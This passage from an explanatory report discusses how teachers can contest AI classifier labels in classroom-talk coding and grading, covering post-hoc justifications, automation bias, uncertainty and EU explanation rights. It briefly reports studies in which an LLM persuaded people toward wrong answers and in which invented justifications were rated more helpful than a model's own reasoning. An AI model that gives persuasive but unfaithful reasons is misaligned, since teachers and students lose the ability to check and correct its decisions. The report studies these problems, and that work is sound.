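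The idea would take little work to try with a classifier. The two invented justifications for "Why did you write seven?", one for each kind of pressing, would be such a pair. A teacher who read both would have a reason to check what the student had been asked to do.

People also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83% of cases, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them afterwards. They found R1's own reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases. That reasoning may not have been fully faithful, but R1 produced it before answering. Asking teachers which explanations help them understand a classifier could therefore lead a developer to choose the less faithful kind.

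#### Whether experience corrects the problem

Whether a teacher who uses a classifier for months learns when to distrust it may depend on finding out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an LLM. The LLM always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for a wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable model persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one.

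These were live conversations, which persuaded people more than one-line hints did, so the percentages may not apply to a written reason next to a label. But teachers who review labels don't normally get an answer key either. A school could give them some feedback by mixing in questions that experts had already labelled and showing the expert label after the teacher judges each one.

The design of the review form also affects how many wrong labels people catch. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount contrary information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct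 the errors they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonus payments made no consistent difference. The task involved no written explanations, but teachers could similarly accept more wrong labels if they can accept a label with one click and must write a paragraph to reject it.

### What someone needs in order to contest a label

Suppose a report on a lesson labels "How did you solve it?" as pressing for accuracy, but the teacher thinks it pressed for reasoning. A useful justification would give the teacher four things.

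| What the teacher needs | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | The TalkMoves codebook lists this question under accuracy | Read the codebook |
| The evidence | The question and the student's line before it | Read the transcript |
| What would have changed the label | "How did you know?" would count as pressing for reasoning | Run the classifier on the changed question |
| What to do next | Ask the student why the method works | Judge whether this suits the lesson |

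The criterion and the evidence can justify the label even if they had no part in producing it. The third item is a claim about the classifier, so it has to match how the classifier behaves. Because models are poor at locating their own decision boundaries, a program should run the changed questions through the classifier instead of asking the model to guess the result.

#### The criterion

The lack of a written criterion is most serious when a model also invents the categories it applies, which researchers call inductive coding. In *Auto-Coding Collaborative Dialogue from Classrooms with Open LLMs Using Zero-Short Prompting*, Sun and Liu (2025) had open models, including Llama and Qwen, do this with more than 210,000 words of dialogue from 38 pairs of university students working on shared problems.

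Experts judged the match between the models' categories and human ones to be moderate to high, although the models' ratings of the categories' clarity and coherence tended to be too high. When Sun and Liu compared the results with established frameworks for collaborative problem solving, they found inconsistent terminology, low recall and poor alignment with theory. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to contest a label. If a model labels the same behaviour "negotiating" in one discussion and "building consensus" in the next, both labels can have good justifications, but two students can't tell whether they were treated alike.

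#### The evidence

Even with a written criterion, a model and an expert may point to different evidence. Hou, Fütterer and colleagues (*LLM-Human Alignment in Evaluating Teacher Questioning Practices*, 2025) gave GPT-4o and o1 a rubric for rating teachers' questions from 1 to 4. A lesson segment scores higher when more of its questions ask students to explain, analyse or justify rather than recall facts. The models rated 28 16-minute segments of German mathematics lessons and quoted their evidence. The researchers compared these ratings and quotes with one trained rater's ratings and 149 highlighted passages.

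GPT-4o came closest to the rater's scores when the prompt told it to identify and classify the questions before rating the segment. Its agreement with the rater was then 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Other trained raters agreed with this rater at 0.48, but the average agreement for all 14 raters in the German study was only 0.23, so the ratings themselves are open to dispute.

The model o1 came closest to the rater's evidence, although its agreement on ratings was only 0.23. Its overlap with the rater's highlights was 14% of all the text that either had marked. It found 52% of the rater's passages, but only 29% of the passages it chose matched one of the rater's. A model can therefore agree more closely with an expert's ratings without relying on evidence closer to the expert's. Bueno and colleagues likewise found little overlap between the sentences LLMs chose and those SHAP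 ranked highest.

o1's other quotations may still have been good evidence despite the low overlap. The rater's highlights were working notes that left out some questions, and o1 often quoted more of the surrounding talk. A teacher can check a quotation directly by finding it in the transcript and comparing it with the rubric.

In one of these lessons, the teacher asks why an equation has no solution when the number under the square root is negative, and a student answers that you can't take the root of a negative number. The rater classified this "why" question as recall, the least demanding type, presumably because the class was reviewing a rule it already knew. A justification that quoted only the question, without the surrounding talk, would make a higher classification look obviously correct.

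#### How certain the label is

A person contesting a decision also needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and overall accuracy can be a poor guide. Kieser and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly predicts whether 930 of 1,000 students will fail a physics exam, an accuracy of 93%. But of the 80 students it predicts will fail, only 30 do, and it misses 20 of the 50 who fail.

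A student who gets a warning should therefore be told that such warnings are right 37.5% of the time, not 93%. That figure is an average over all the warnings, and Kieser and colleagues argue that a teacher needs to know how uncertain the particular prediction is. They recommend that AI systems generally avoid high-impact decisions when that uncertainty is large. A persuasive written reason works against this advice if it makes an uncertain prediction look certain.

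#### The next step

Teachers may value a comment that helps them teach even if they doubt the accompanying score. In a pilot of an AI grading platform, *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) found that school teachers cared more about written comments than numeric scores, especially comments that revealed misconceptions and suggested what to do next. Such a comment can be useful without explaining the score.

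The comment still has to match the score. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), students questioned AI scores that seemed too low for the praise beside them, and teachers often stepped in to interpret the feedback. A good suggestion can also be based on a wrong label. "Ask students to explain their thinking more often" is generally sound advice, but it will frustrate a teacher who did this all lesson if the classifier mislabelled the questions.

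### Legal duties to explain

Some of these needs have legal backing in the European Union. According to Kieser and colleagues, the AI Act treats most AI systems in education as high-risk because they can affect the course of a person's education and career. These systems must meet requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency and human oversight. Kieser and colleagues worry about the burden on low-stakes tools, such as practice platforms that give automatic feedback, and call for finer categories. They also cite Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which they interpret as giving people a right to an explanation of the logic behind automated decisions that affect them.

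Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the rules on high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so schools should check the current official text for the dates that apply to them.

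Explaining the system's role doesn't require explaining what happened inside the network. A school could truthfully tell a student that a classifier suggested a level for an essay, and that a teacher read the essay against a named rubric and set the grade. If the school instead gave the model's own justification as the reason for the suggested level, it would be making a claim about the classifier that it had not tested.
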